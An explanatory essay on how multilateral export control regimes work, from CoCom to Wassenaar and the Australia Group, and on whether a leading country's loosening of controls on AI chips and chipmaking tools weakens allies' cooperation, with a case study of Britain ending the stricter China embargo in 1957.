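# Multilateral export controls on dual-use technology and how one country's loosening affects its allies' cooperation

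## What export control regimes are and how they work

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use technology, meaning goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A precision machine tool can cut parts for a wind turbine or a uranium centrifuge, and the chips that train commercial AI models can also run weapons simulations.

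One country's refusal to sell achieves little if companies elsewhere make the sale instead, which trade specialists call backfilling. States that make sensitive technology have therefore coordinated their controls since the start of the Cold War, mainly through multilateral regimes. These are standing arrangements in which many states agree on common control lists and implement them through national law. The first was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the communist countries until 1994. The four regimes operating today are the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group. Smaller groups of states have also adopted matching controls outside any regime's formal decisions, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking machines. The Congressional Research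 Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* calls this kind of coordination plurilateral rather than multilateral.

None of these arrangements can compel a government to refuse a sale. They work to the extent that each member expects the others to refuse similar sales, and that expectation can weaken when one member, often the United States, loosens its own controls.

### From control list to licence

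Suppose a German company wants to sell a high-precision machine tool to a factory outside Europe. It first checks the control list, the official catalogue of items that may not leave the country without permission. Entries define items by measurable properties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, uses positioning accuracy as one measure for machine tools. Its dual-use list, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated in *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), also specifies the test conditions. The machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it.

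If the machine is on the list, the company applies for a licence, which is government permission for a particular export. The application gives the machine's specifications, the buyer and the intended use. Under the same nuclear guidelines, the government should obtain a statement from the end user about what the machine will do and where, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any copy will be used in a nuclear explosive programme or a nuclear facility outside international inspection. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the exporting government should also secure the right to approve or refuse any resale to a third country.

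Officials then check the end user, the organisation that will operate the machine. They consider whether a factory of this kind needs a tool of this accuracy, and whether the buyer has previously procured goods illegally or diverted a purchase. For chemical and biological items, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) add a check on the credibility of any intermediary brokers and distributors. Both sets of guidelines also call for a "catch-all" power, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be destined for a weapons programme.

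The government approves the export, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it. After a refusal, it sends the other members of the regime a denial notification, a notice of what it refused and why. The buyer may then take its order to a company in another member state. Some regimes therefore have a no-undercut rule, under which members commit to consult the government that refused a sale before approving it themselves.

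In the Australia Group, the no-undercut rule covers only an "essentially identical" export, meaning the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment of the same or similar performance, for the same consignee. It does not cover an order from a different company, even one in the same city. A government considering an export that another member has refused must consult that member but may still approve the sale. This duty ends if the refusal expires or the member rescinds it, so a government that reverses its own refusal frees its partners from having to consult it about that sale.

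### CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, grew out of talks among the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), gives the fullest contemporary description. When the committee began work on 1 January 1950, its seven members were those three countries, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more joined by 1953, among them West Germany and Japan. Membership eventually reached 17, consisting of the NATO allies except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (Jamestown Foundation, 2023). The members worked under a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, and their delegates met secretly in Paris.

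They kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Few governments wanted to sell the Soviet Union weapons or reactors, so most of the argument concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The strictest part of that list was an embargo, which by one estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment covered 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 170 items by August 1954 and covered 149 in 1976.

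A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed CoCom to grant an exception for that sale. Its government sent the request to Paris, where delegates met every week. They had 18 days to decide, with an automatic extension of two weeks. The decision had to be unanimous, so a single objection denied the sale the committee's approval. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31.

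The 3 per cent refusal rate is an incomplete measure of the veto's effect because it leaves out requests that governments never made. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, awkward cases often bypassed the committee, either because a government saw no need to submit them or because it preferred to settle them with its allies at the highest level. Britain did so when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead despite the committee's decision. A State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years.

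CoCom's decisions had no legal force, but governments often complied with them, in the early years partly because of American aid. US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's whole trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. An American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, though Washington never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted almost four decades longer. West German and French officials whom the Office of Technology Assessment consulted in the late 1970s complained about American delays and rivalry but still thought the committee useful. The office called this evidence impressionistic, but it suggests that the allies had their own reasons for staying.

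The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's target. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* (the People's Republic of China), the members accepted an American proposal in late 1993 to close CoCom and create a successor. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, and the successor did not begin operating until more than two years later. In the meantime, the former members kept using the old lists, but each decided for itself what to license.

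### The four present regimes

The successor was the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where 28 states agreed on it in December 1995. It has the widest scope of the four regimes, covering conventional arms and dual-use items that range from special materials to electronics, computers, lasers and aerospace. Its dual-use list includes chips and chipmaking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including Russia. China and Taiwan are not members.

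The other three regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with meetings in London in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to build a bomb. It has 48 member governments, including China and Russia, according to its self-description in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It focuses on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and its members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them.

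The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after United Nations investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western countries. It has 42 participating states plus the European Union, and is the only one of the four regimes without Russia (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). The membership criteria that the WTO has set out include a system for notifying others of denials.

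| Regime | What it covers | Members | How it decides | Must members report refusals? | No-undercut rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 42 states | Consensus | Yes, for listed dual-use items refused to non-members | No. Members report afterwards if they approve a sensitive item that another refused |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states | Consensus | Yes, for dual-use items | Yes |
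| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and related dual-use items | 35 states | Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons materials and related dual-use items | 42 states and the EU | Consensus | Yes | Yes, except for refusals under catch-all powers |

Members of a regime decide by consensus on list entries, guidelines and the admission of new members. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, point out that this gives each member a veto. Türkiye has kept Cyprus out of the missile regime for years in this way, and Russia has blocked every applicant from the EU or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004. One state can also keep a new technology off a common list, which has been a serious problem in Wassenaar since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

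Members of the present export control regimes can block a change to the control list but not another member's individual sale. CoCom's members could block both. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states explicitly that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), protects national discretion more than the other regimes' rules do. It makes the decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales. The 2014 version, in the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), keeps both provisions.

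Suppose the Netherlands refuses to license a machine for a factory in a non-member country, and Japan approves an essentially identical sale a year later. Japan need not consult the Dutch first. If the machine is on one of the two lists of especially sensitive items, Japan must tell the other members about its approval, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, but the machine may already be running by then. Japan has no such duty for items on the ordinary dual-use list. Members report refusals of those items only in bulk, twice a year. In the text as amended to 2002, the suggested contents of these reports include the destination country and the number of licences but not the buyer's name, so a government could unknowingly approve a sale that another member had refused.

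The reporting has also had gaps. The US General Accounting Office's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that the regimes often lacked basic information and needed more complete and timely reports on licensing to monitor what countries of concern were trying to buy. That finding is more than 20 years old, and outsiders can hardly tell how much the reporting has improved since then because the exchanges are confidential.

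The common lists still matter because many governments built their own laws around them. Wolf and Weinstein, who argue for a new regime in *COCOM's daughter?*, write that when earlier American administrations asked allies for controls with wider aims, the allies replied that their laws let them restrict little beyond the regime lists. The Netherlands and Japan have since found ways under their own laws to control chipmaking tools. But where an ally's law depends on the lists, a deadlock over them limits what that ally can do even when it agrees with Washington.

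### American controls and their reach abroad

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists several statutes under which the United States restricts exports. The main one for dual-use technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the dual-use controls and can add to them without the agreement of any multilateral regime.

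The US Commerce Department maintains the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government regards as a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed party with the items specified in its entry, which often covers everything under the department's jurisdiction, including goods that would otherwise need no licence. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

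How much trade a licence requirement stops depends on the review policy that officials apply. Under a policy of denial, they refuse applications. Under a presumption of denial, they may approve an unusually strong application, and under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. A government can therefore loosen a control without changing the control list. If it moves a product from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, exporters still need licences, but they may now get them. Partners find such a change hard to measure because the United States generally keeps individual licensing decisions confidential.

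The foreign direct product rule, the instrument with the longest reach, applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or components. For example, a Taiwanese company that makes a chip for a Chinese customer probably uses American design software and machines. The company needs a US licence if the chip is the direct product of technology the rule specifies and the rule covers the customer or destination, even though no American company is a party to the sale and nothing is shipped from the United States. In 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, and Huawei lost access to its main manufacturer.

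Such a rule is an extraterritorial control, one that a state applies to the conduct of companies in another state. Allies disliked the practice long before anyone applied it to chips. Under CoCom, a French firm that wanted to resell a product it had obtained under an American licence had to apply to the American government again, as though it were an American firm. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that these re-export decisions were unpredictable and sometimes political. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States stop some sales that an ally would allow, so it can partly replace the ally's consent. Its effectiveness depends on how much foreign manufacturers rely on American inputs, and each use gives them a reason to reduce that reliance.

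### AI chips and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of such calculations, and a data centre may link tens of thousands of these chips. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones and relies chiefly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, and its own manufacturers, though they have had to work with less advanced equipment.

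That equipment is the second point of control. A factory makes a chip by building up dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto the disc with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details, which allow more transistors on a chip. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. DUV remains in wide use because most layers of even an advanced chip do not need EUV. A factory without EUV can also print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, though this costs more and produces more defective chips. Controlling EUV alone therefore slows an advanced chipmaker but does not stop it.

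Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It also leads the market for advanced DUV machines, where its competitor is Nikon of Japan. ASML needs foreign parts to build its EUV machines. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and ASML's American subsidiary in San Diego develops the light source, which gives the United States legal grounds to control the machines' export.

Lithography is only one step in making a chip. Other machines deposit thin films of material on the disc, etch the pattern into them and inspect the result. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the largest suppliers of these machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them in deposition and etching. If the United States alone bars a Chinese factory from buying American etching machines, the factory can buy from Tokyo Electron instead. If Japan adopts the same controls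 but the Netherlands does not, the factory can still buy lithography machines from ASML.

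## Why one country's reversal might change what its partners do

The United States has reason to want Japan to match its controls on etching machines, but Japan's reasons for refusing to sell them depend partly on what the United States does. If the United States lets its companies sell again, the Japanese government has to decide whether its refusal is still worth the lost orders.

### How loosening can weaken cooperation

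The most direct effect is that a partner gains less security by refusing to export. A government gives up export earnings to keep a technology out of a rival's hands. If the rival gets an equivalent product from the country that organised the controls, the partner still loses the orders but protects very little. Companies reason similarly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

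Loosening may also change how dangerous a partner thinks the technology is. An ally may have restricted a machine mainly because American officials warned that it would help the Chinese military. If those officials then approve sales of comparable machines, the ally may suspect that they exaggerated the threat. How far it should revise its view depends on why they changed course. If China has learned to make the machine itself, the control had become pointless, and ending it is not evidence that the threat was small. Trading a control for an unrelated concession is more damaging, because partners learn that the leading country will bargain over it. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and had reversed the decision by August, reportedly in return for China relaxing its own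 controls on critical minerals.

Even a government that still believes in a control has to defend it at home. Its exporters and members of parliament will ask why the country's companies should give up Chinese customers while American companies win theirs back. The sacrifice was already uneven, since Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade with China than the United States does. According to Park (2026), *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried in 2023 that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms. The United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking tools in October 2022, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join. One reason, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, was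 to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Resuming those sales would undo that assurance.

Partners also have to consider what the leader will do next. A company that gives up a market may never recover it, because its customers find other suppliers or develop their own, and a government that adopts a control risks Chinese retaliation. Both will accept these risks more readily if they expect the leader to keep its own controls in place. In the 1970s, American and foreign firms complained that they could not plan because of "light switch" diplomacy, in which Washington turned controls on and off in response to Soviet behaviour. Park sees a similar problem in the Trump administration's internal disagreements over H20 sales, which created doubt about whether American policy was credible. Such doubts can spread to controls that the leader has not changed,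 whereas partners' controls lose security value only for goods that the leader's sales can replace.

### What keeps partners in place

Some partners would refuse to sell no matter what Washington did, because they regard the buyer as a danger to themselves. Others have built the controls into their own law and practice. *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (Cupitt and Grillot, 1997) points out that CoCom's former members kept their controls after it closed, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed. Habit and the plan for a successor regime may partly explain this.

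Fear of American penalties is another restraint. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule, and it can threaten to cut a foreign company off from American parts. A leader that has loosened its own controls keeps these powers but will find them harder to justify, and its threats may be hard to believe. Drezner (2000) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that a coalition has good reason to threaten defectors with punishment, but less reason to carry it out once someone defects. By then punishment can no longer prevent the sale, and it may hurt the countries that impose it.

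Loosening can also improve relations. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) reports that American officials generally favoured broader restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc than their allies did. A partner that never wanted a control will welcome its removal, and may then enforce the remaining ones more willingly. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo on militarily significant goods. Lind and Mastanduno argue that broader controls are harder to enforce and encourage defection. A partner that follows the leader in dropping a control has therefore not necessarily become less cooperative. It would be a stronger sign of reduced cooperation if the partner also stopped enforcing controls that the leader still wants.

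### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A leading country and a partner country make machines that do the same job, and a rival wants to buy them. Selling would earn the partner 2 billion a year. Its government values keeping all such machines from the rival at 3 billion a year, and believes its own sales would destroy this benefit. As long as the leader refuses to sell, the partner does better by refusing too, because it gives up 2 billion to keep a benefit it values at 3 billion.

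Now suppose the leader starts selling. The partner's refusal can still limit how many machines the rival gets, but the partner's government values that limit at only 1 billion. Refusing still costs 2 billion, so the partner starts selling too, even though its view of the rival has not changed.

The outcome is different if the leader sells something that cannot replace the partner's machine. Suppose the partner's refusal is still worth 2.5 billion after the leader's sales. That is more than the 2 billion the partner loses in sales, so it continues to refuse. With these figures, the partner will keep refusing as long as its refusal retains at least two-thirds of its original value.

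A penalty can also restore compliance. When the leader sells a substitute, the partner is 1 billion better off selling, so it will comply if it expects the penalty to cost it more than 1 billion. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that the leader will carry out the threat, the threatened penalty has to exceed 2 billion.

| Situation (invented figures, in billions a year) | Security value of refusing | Sales given up | Expected penalty for selling | Net gain from refusing | Partner's choice |
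|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader also refuses | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 | Refuse |
| Leader sells a substitute | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Sell |
| Leader sells something that leaves most of the value intact | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | Refuse |
| Leader sells a substitute and threatens a penalty | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Refuse |

Merely expecting a reversal can have the same effect as an actual one. Suppose the partner must commit itself for a year before it knows whether the leader will sell a substitute. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader will sell, refusing is worth 2 billion on average, the same as it costs. If it thinks the chance is higher, it does better to sell, even though the leader has not yet loosened its controls. Political anger about unequal sacrifice would add to the cost of refusing, and doubts about the threat would reduce the 3 billion.

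In the example, the partner wants to refuse as long as the leader does, which may make cooperation look easier than it is. Drezner compares the enforcement of joint sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country gains if all refuse to sell, but each gains more by selling while the others refuse. Suppose the leader's refusal alone gave the partner security worth 2 billion. The partner would then get 4 billion in security and sales combined if it sold, but only 3 billion if it refused. It would therefore need another reason to cooperate even before the leader loosened its controls.

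### Are chips and chipmaking tools substitutes?

Whether an American reversal undermines a Dutch or Japanese control depends on which American product returns to the market. Etching machines from America's Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron are at least partial substitutes for each other. CSIS estimated in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace the restricted American tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States therefore asked both countries to promise not to replace the lost American sales with their own. If American companies resumed these sales, a Japanese refusal to supply equivalent machines would achieve little.

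Etching and lithography machines are complements, because a chip factory needs both. The United States also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to withhold their advanced lithography machines, and CSIS considered their control over the supply of these machines even stronger than America's position in other tools. If Washington allowed etching machines into China again, the Dutch refusal to sell advanced lithography machines would still matter, and might matter more, because it would then be the main obstacle to advanced production. However, if either the Netherlands or Japan loosened its lithography controls, it could undermine the other's, because ASML and Nikon compete in DUV machines.

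A Chinese AI company can use either imported Nvidia chips or Huawei chips made in China with foreign tools, so American chip sales reduce the effect of Dutch and Japanese tool controls on the computing power available in China. How much depends on how many chips China is allowed to buy and how powerful they are. But imported chips do not give Chinese factories the means to make their own, and they may take customers away from Huawei. A government that restricts tools to preserve a lead in manufacturing therefore has less reason to reconsider its controls than one that wants to limit Chinese military AI in the next few years. This suggests that chip sales endanger allied tool controls more by making them look unfair or unlikely to last than by making them useless.

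### What studies of cooperation have found

Most of the systematic research concerns economic sanctions, which governments impose to make another country change its policies. *Coercive Cooperation* (Martin, 1992) combines game theory with a statistical analysis of 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and four case studies, one on high-technology controls against the Soviet Union. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek, 2019) summarises the three routes to cooperation in Martin's models. Countries may have overlapping interests, or a powerful state may force the others to join. In the third case, a prisoner's dilemma, each country would rather leave the sacrifice to the others, but institutions can help them cooperate.

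How a partner reacts to a reversal depends on why it adopted the control. A partner with its own interest in the control would probably keep it, while one that joined under pressure would drop it when the pressure ended. In a prisoner's dilemma, a reversal by the leading country would remove much of its partners' reason to restrict their own exports.

The statistical results are most relevant to credibility. A leading state wins partners with threats or side payments, which work only if the partners believe it will follow through. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that a leader becomes more believable when it adopts measures that are costly to itself and acts through an international institution, because backing down would then damage its standing. In the 99 cases, costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. The American decision to restrict chipmaking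 tools before asking allies to do the same fits this pattern.

A very serious dispute could also explain the correlation, by making the leader willing to bear high costs and its allies willing to join. Martin acknowledges that the data include only sanctions that a state imposed, and that the cost variable indicates the leader's strategy but does not directly measure the damage from backing down. The results concern how coalitions form. They make it plausible that a leader loses partners when it stops bearing costs, but Martin did not test that directly.

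Drezner examined what happens after a coalition has formed, using a collection of sanctions episodes from 1914 to 1990 compiled by the economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Significant cooperation occurred in only 10 of 110 episodes. Drezner compared how much the target country conceded with how many other countries had joined the leader and whether an international organisation had backed the sanctions. Without such backing, more cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions than when the leader acted alone. When an organisation had backed the sanctions, more cooperation was associated with larger concessions in the estimates, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance on one of Drezner's two measures.

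Drezner concludes that backsliding by governments was a greater problem for sanctions coalitions than secret trading by companies in the member countries. The sanctions were doing economic harm, since the average cost to the target rose from about 1 per cent of its national product when the leader acted alone to 3.6 per cent with significant cooperation. Each government's willingness to cooperate depends on how many others do, so one departure can set off more, and a target that expects this has a reason to wait. Exporters who depend on the lost trade press for an end to the sanctions, and their case gets stronger the longer the sanctions fail. An international organisation can counter this by reassuring members that the others are still committed and by giving governments an answer to domestic critics.

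The evidence for backsliding is mostly indirect. Drezner's regressions measure what the target conceded, not which governments left a coalition or when. Only 24 of the episodes had an international organisation's support. Later research on more cases also challenged the idea that cooperation is often counterproductive. Walentek reports that Bapat and Morgan's 2009 study of 888 sanctions threats and impositions found multilateral sanctions more successful on average than unilateral ones, and that an update with 1,412 cases confirmed this. Their results still favoured coordination through an international organisation when a coalition made several demands at once.

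Walentek revisited why countries join sanctions, using 145 episodes between 1945 and 2005 in which an international organisation was involved and one country clearly led. Walentek measured each leader's reputation by averaging its commitment to sanctions over its previous five episodes. Leaders with a strong record had about four times the odds of heading a multilateral effort as leaders with a weak one. Long membership of the coordinating organisation also raised those odds, mainly for leaders with a weak or average record.

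Walentek explains the value of long membership with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two countries can sustain cooperation if the probability that they will deal with each other again is at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. With a cost of 2 billion and a benefit of 3 billion, that probability has to be at least two-thirds. If a partial loosening by the leader cut the benefit to 2.5 billion, the probability would have to be at least 80 per cent.

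The best evidence about export controls themselves is historical. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) traces how the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom from 1949 to 1990. Lind and Mastanduno, who draw on that research, write that as Washington requested more exceptions in the 1970s, other members did too. This bears more directly on the question than any sanctions statistic, because the country leading the controls was itself asking for permission to sell. But détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, made trade with the Soviet Union more attractive to every member at the same time, so the allies might have asked for more exceptions anyway.

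### How far the findings apply to export controls

Sanctions and export controls both require several countries to give up sales that any one of them could make, so the findings on credibility should apply fairly well to export controls. They may matter even more there, because export controls can last much longer. In Drezner's data, sanctions lasted about five years on average, and the most common length was less than a year, while CoCom operated for 44 years. Over such a long period, a partner has to predict American policy under several future presidents, and the target has time to develop its own technology.

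Findings about the success of sanctions apply less well to export controls. Sanctions succeed when the target makes a concession, but an export control can succeed without one if the target fails to get the technology. Losing a coalition member also matters less if that country does not make the restricted product. Unlike grain or oil, which many countries can supply, EUV machines are sold by only one company, so most other governments could leave the coalition without giving Chinese factories access to one.

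The leader's power over its partners also differs. Sanctions coalitions usually rely on persuasion, threats and payments, but under the foreign direct product rule an ally may remain outwardly aligned after an American reversal only because its companies still need an American licence to sell. However, the agreement on chipmaking tools is not backed by the kind of organisation that Drezner found so valuable. Martin and Drezner were also both mainly interested in whether other countries follow the leader or desert it, and neither measured what happens when the leader is the first to loosen.

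### Telling cause from coincidence

The simplest way to check whether a reversal changed a partner's behaviour is to compare dates. In early 1980, Argentina abandoned its pledge to limit grain sales to the Soviet Union. The United States did not lift its embargo until more than a year later, so that decision cannot have caused Argentina's. The date a partner learned of a planned reversal may matter more than the date it took effect, since governments often consult partners or leak plans in advance.

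The reasons governments give for their decisions are useful evidence but can mislead. A government that wants to sell has an interest in blaming American inconsistency, and one that depends on American protection may keep its complaints private. Explanations given in confidence or before the outcome was known deserve more weight than a later public defence. So do statements that were awkward for the speaker, such as a minister's admission that a control would be hard to defend if American firms were selling.

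Licensing decisions are better evidence of a partner's cooperation than speeches, because a government may criticise Washington while still refusing sales, or promise solidarity while approving more of them. But these decisions are often hard to observe. CSIS noted that the Netherlands could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Trade statistics and company accounts can provide some of the missing information. Refusal counts are harder to interpret, since a fall may only mean that companies have stopped applying for licences they do not expect to get.

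A partner that loosens its controls soon after the leader, and blames the leader, may have acted mainly for another reason. It may have elected a new government, or the buyer may have made a better offer, as the Soviet Union did when it offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price for grain. The pattern of the partner's decisions can help to separate these explanations. If it relaxes controls only on goods that the leader now sells, a likely reason is that those controls have lost their security value. If it keeps its existing controls but refuses to adopt new ones, it may doubt that the leader will maintain them. If several partners relax controls at once, including controls on goods that the leader's sales cannot replace, a common cause such as détente becomes more likely.

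## Britain ends the stricter embargo on China, 1957

In 1957 America's allies loosened their controls on trade with China while the United States kept its complete embargo. The allies were not following an American reversal, so the case is a useful comparison with those in which Washington moved first.

### The longer list for China

The United States cut off trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. That trade was worth $191 million in 1950 and fell to $25 million by 1952. America's allies did not go as far, but they agreed to ban the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". In September 1952, as Japan joined CoCom, the members created a China Committee, or CHINCOM, to run the extra controls. By 1957 the same 15 governments belonged to both committees.

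The gap widened in 1954, when CoCom's members shortened the Soviet list without making the same cuts for China. According to *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* (1957), this carried out a policy the United States had adopted the year before. By helping to loosen controls on the Soviet Union, the United States made the stricter controls on China harder to defend.

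According to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, a study from the late 1950s, critics of the stricter embargo argued that the fighting in Korea had ended, that the Soviet Union could buy goods China could not and pass them on, and that the embargo made China more dependent on Moscow.

American officials could reply that buying through the Soviet Union cost China money. A review by several US agencies, summarised in Kalijarvi's July 1955 memorandum, estimated that all the special controls together cost China $155 million to $245 million a year. But most of that came from the United States alone refusing Chinese imports and blocking Chinese funds, and the smaller part came from the allies' longer list of barred exports.

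### Exceptions before the break

Members could sell barred goods to China under two exceptions procedures. For most of the goods also barred to the Soviet Union, a government had to consult the other members beforehand and justify the sale. For goods on the special China list, it only had to notify them afterwards, so they had no chance to object before the goods left.

Kalijarvi reports that members presented exceptions worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Most of the increase came in the second half of 1956, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), and members mainly used the procedure that required only notification. The 1956 exceptions equalled almost two-fifths of the $202 million of goods that China recorded importing from CHINCOM countries. China's recorded imports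 of metals and machinery doubled to about $40 million.

The exceptions may have helped keep Britain in the system for a time. Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 1957 that Britain could relax the controls only in consultation with its allies, but that the exceptions procedure gave it "some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

The American offer that April would have reduced this latitude. The newspaper report *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, from Papers Past, describes a proposal to the 14 allies with three main elements. Some civilian goods would come off the China list, others would stay on it and be added to the Soviet list under looser control, and the rules on exceptions would tighten. Allied exporters would have gained some Chinese customers but faced new restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc.

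Britain had already warned that merely moving items from the China list to the Soviet list would not win general acceptance. The warning was in a paper that Lloyd had handed over in March, and Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, reminded the State Department of it in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)*. He added that more than 100 members of Parliament, from both sides of the House, had backed a motion deploring the embargo's damage to British exports.

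### The negotiation of May 1957

CHINCOM took up two proposals on 7 May. France wanted to eliminate the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items if the members tightened controls on the rest. Neither proposal won the unanimous support it needed.

The United States then made concessions in several steps. On 21 May a small group of delegates, none of them American or British, proposed a compromise. The United States accepted it on 23 May for the sake of unanimity, and most of the other members also accepted it. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal refused but stayed in the talks, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

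The committee tried once more on 27 May. That day Lloyd told the House of Commons, as Hansard records, that the government still believed the differential should not continue. On 30 May he announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc.

Britain continued to bar exports to China of anything it barred to the Soviet Union, and Lloyd promised to go on cooperating with the allies. But Hansard shows that Britain quickly loosened its other controls. British exporters could now get a licence on request to ship China anything they could ship to the Soviet bloc without one. Exporters of goods subject to Soviet-bloc quotas had to wait until the members had discussed quotas for China.

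### Who followed, and why

An opposition member asked Lloyd that day whether the other countries would do the same. Lloyd replied that they had not yet made their attitudes clear. He thought they had been waiting to hear from Britain, and expected most of them to follow.

Norway also ended the stricter embargo within days, according to Time. Japan followed in July by freeing 272 items, including trucks, ships, electric motors and special steels. Its prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, had first visited the United States, partly to seek approval for relaxing the controls. A year later, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Commerce (Kearns)* stated that every participating country except the United States had decided, after the Paris talks, to reduce its controls on China to the Soviet-bloc level.

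| Members | View of the differential before the talks | Response to the compromise of 23 May | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Objected on principle | Refused | Ended it on 30 May 1957 |
| Norway | Objected on principle | Refused | Followed within days |
| Denmark, Portugal | Objected on principle | Refused | Followed by July 1958 at the latest |
| Japan | Objected on principle | Reserved its position | Freed 272 items in July 1957 |
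| France, West Germany | Objected on principle | Apparently accepted | Followed by July 1958 at the latest |
| Canada | Not among the seven that objected on principle | Reserved its position | Followed by July 1958 at the latest |
| Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Turkey | Not among the seven that objected on principle | Apparently accepted | Followed by July 1958 at the latest |
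| United States | Wanted to keep a differential | Accepted | Kept its complete embargo |

The seven governments that objected on principle held that China should face the same criteria as the European Soviet bloc. American officials disagreed about how far commercial interests motivated this objection. The 1955 review had found that the allies' objections were mainly political, except in Japan's case. Two years later the CIA attributed the pressure largely to trading interests, especially in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. Both may have been right when written, since business lobbying in Britain had become very visible by 1957.

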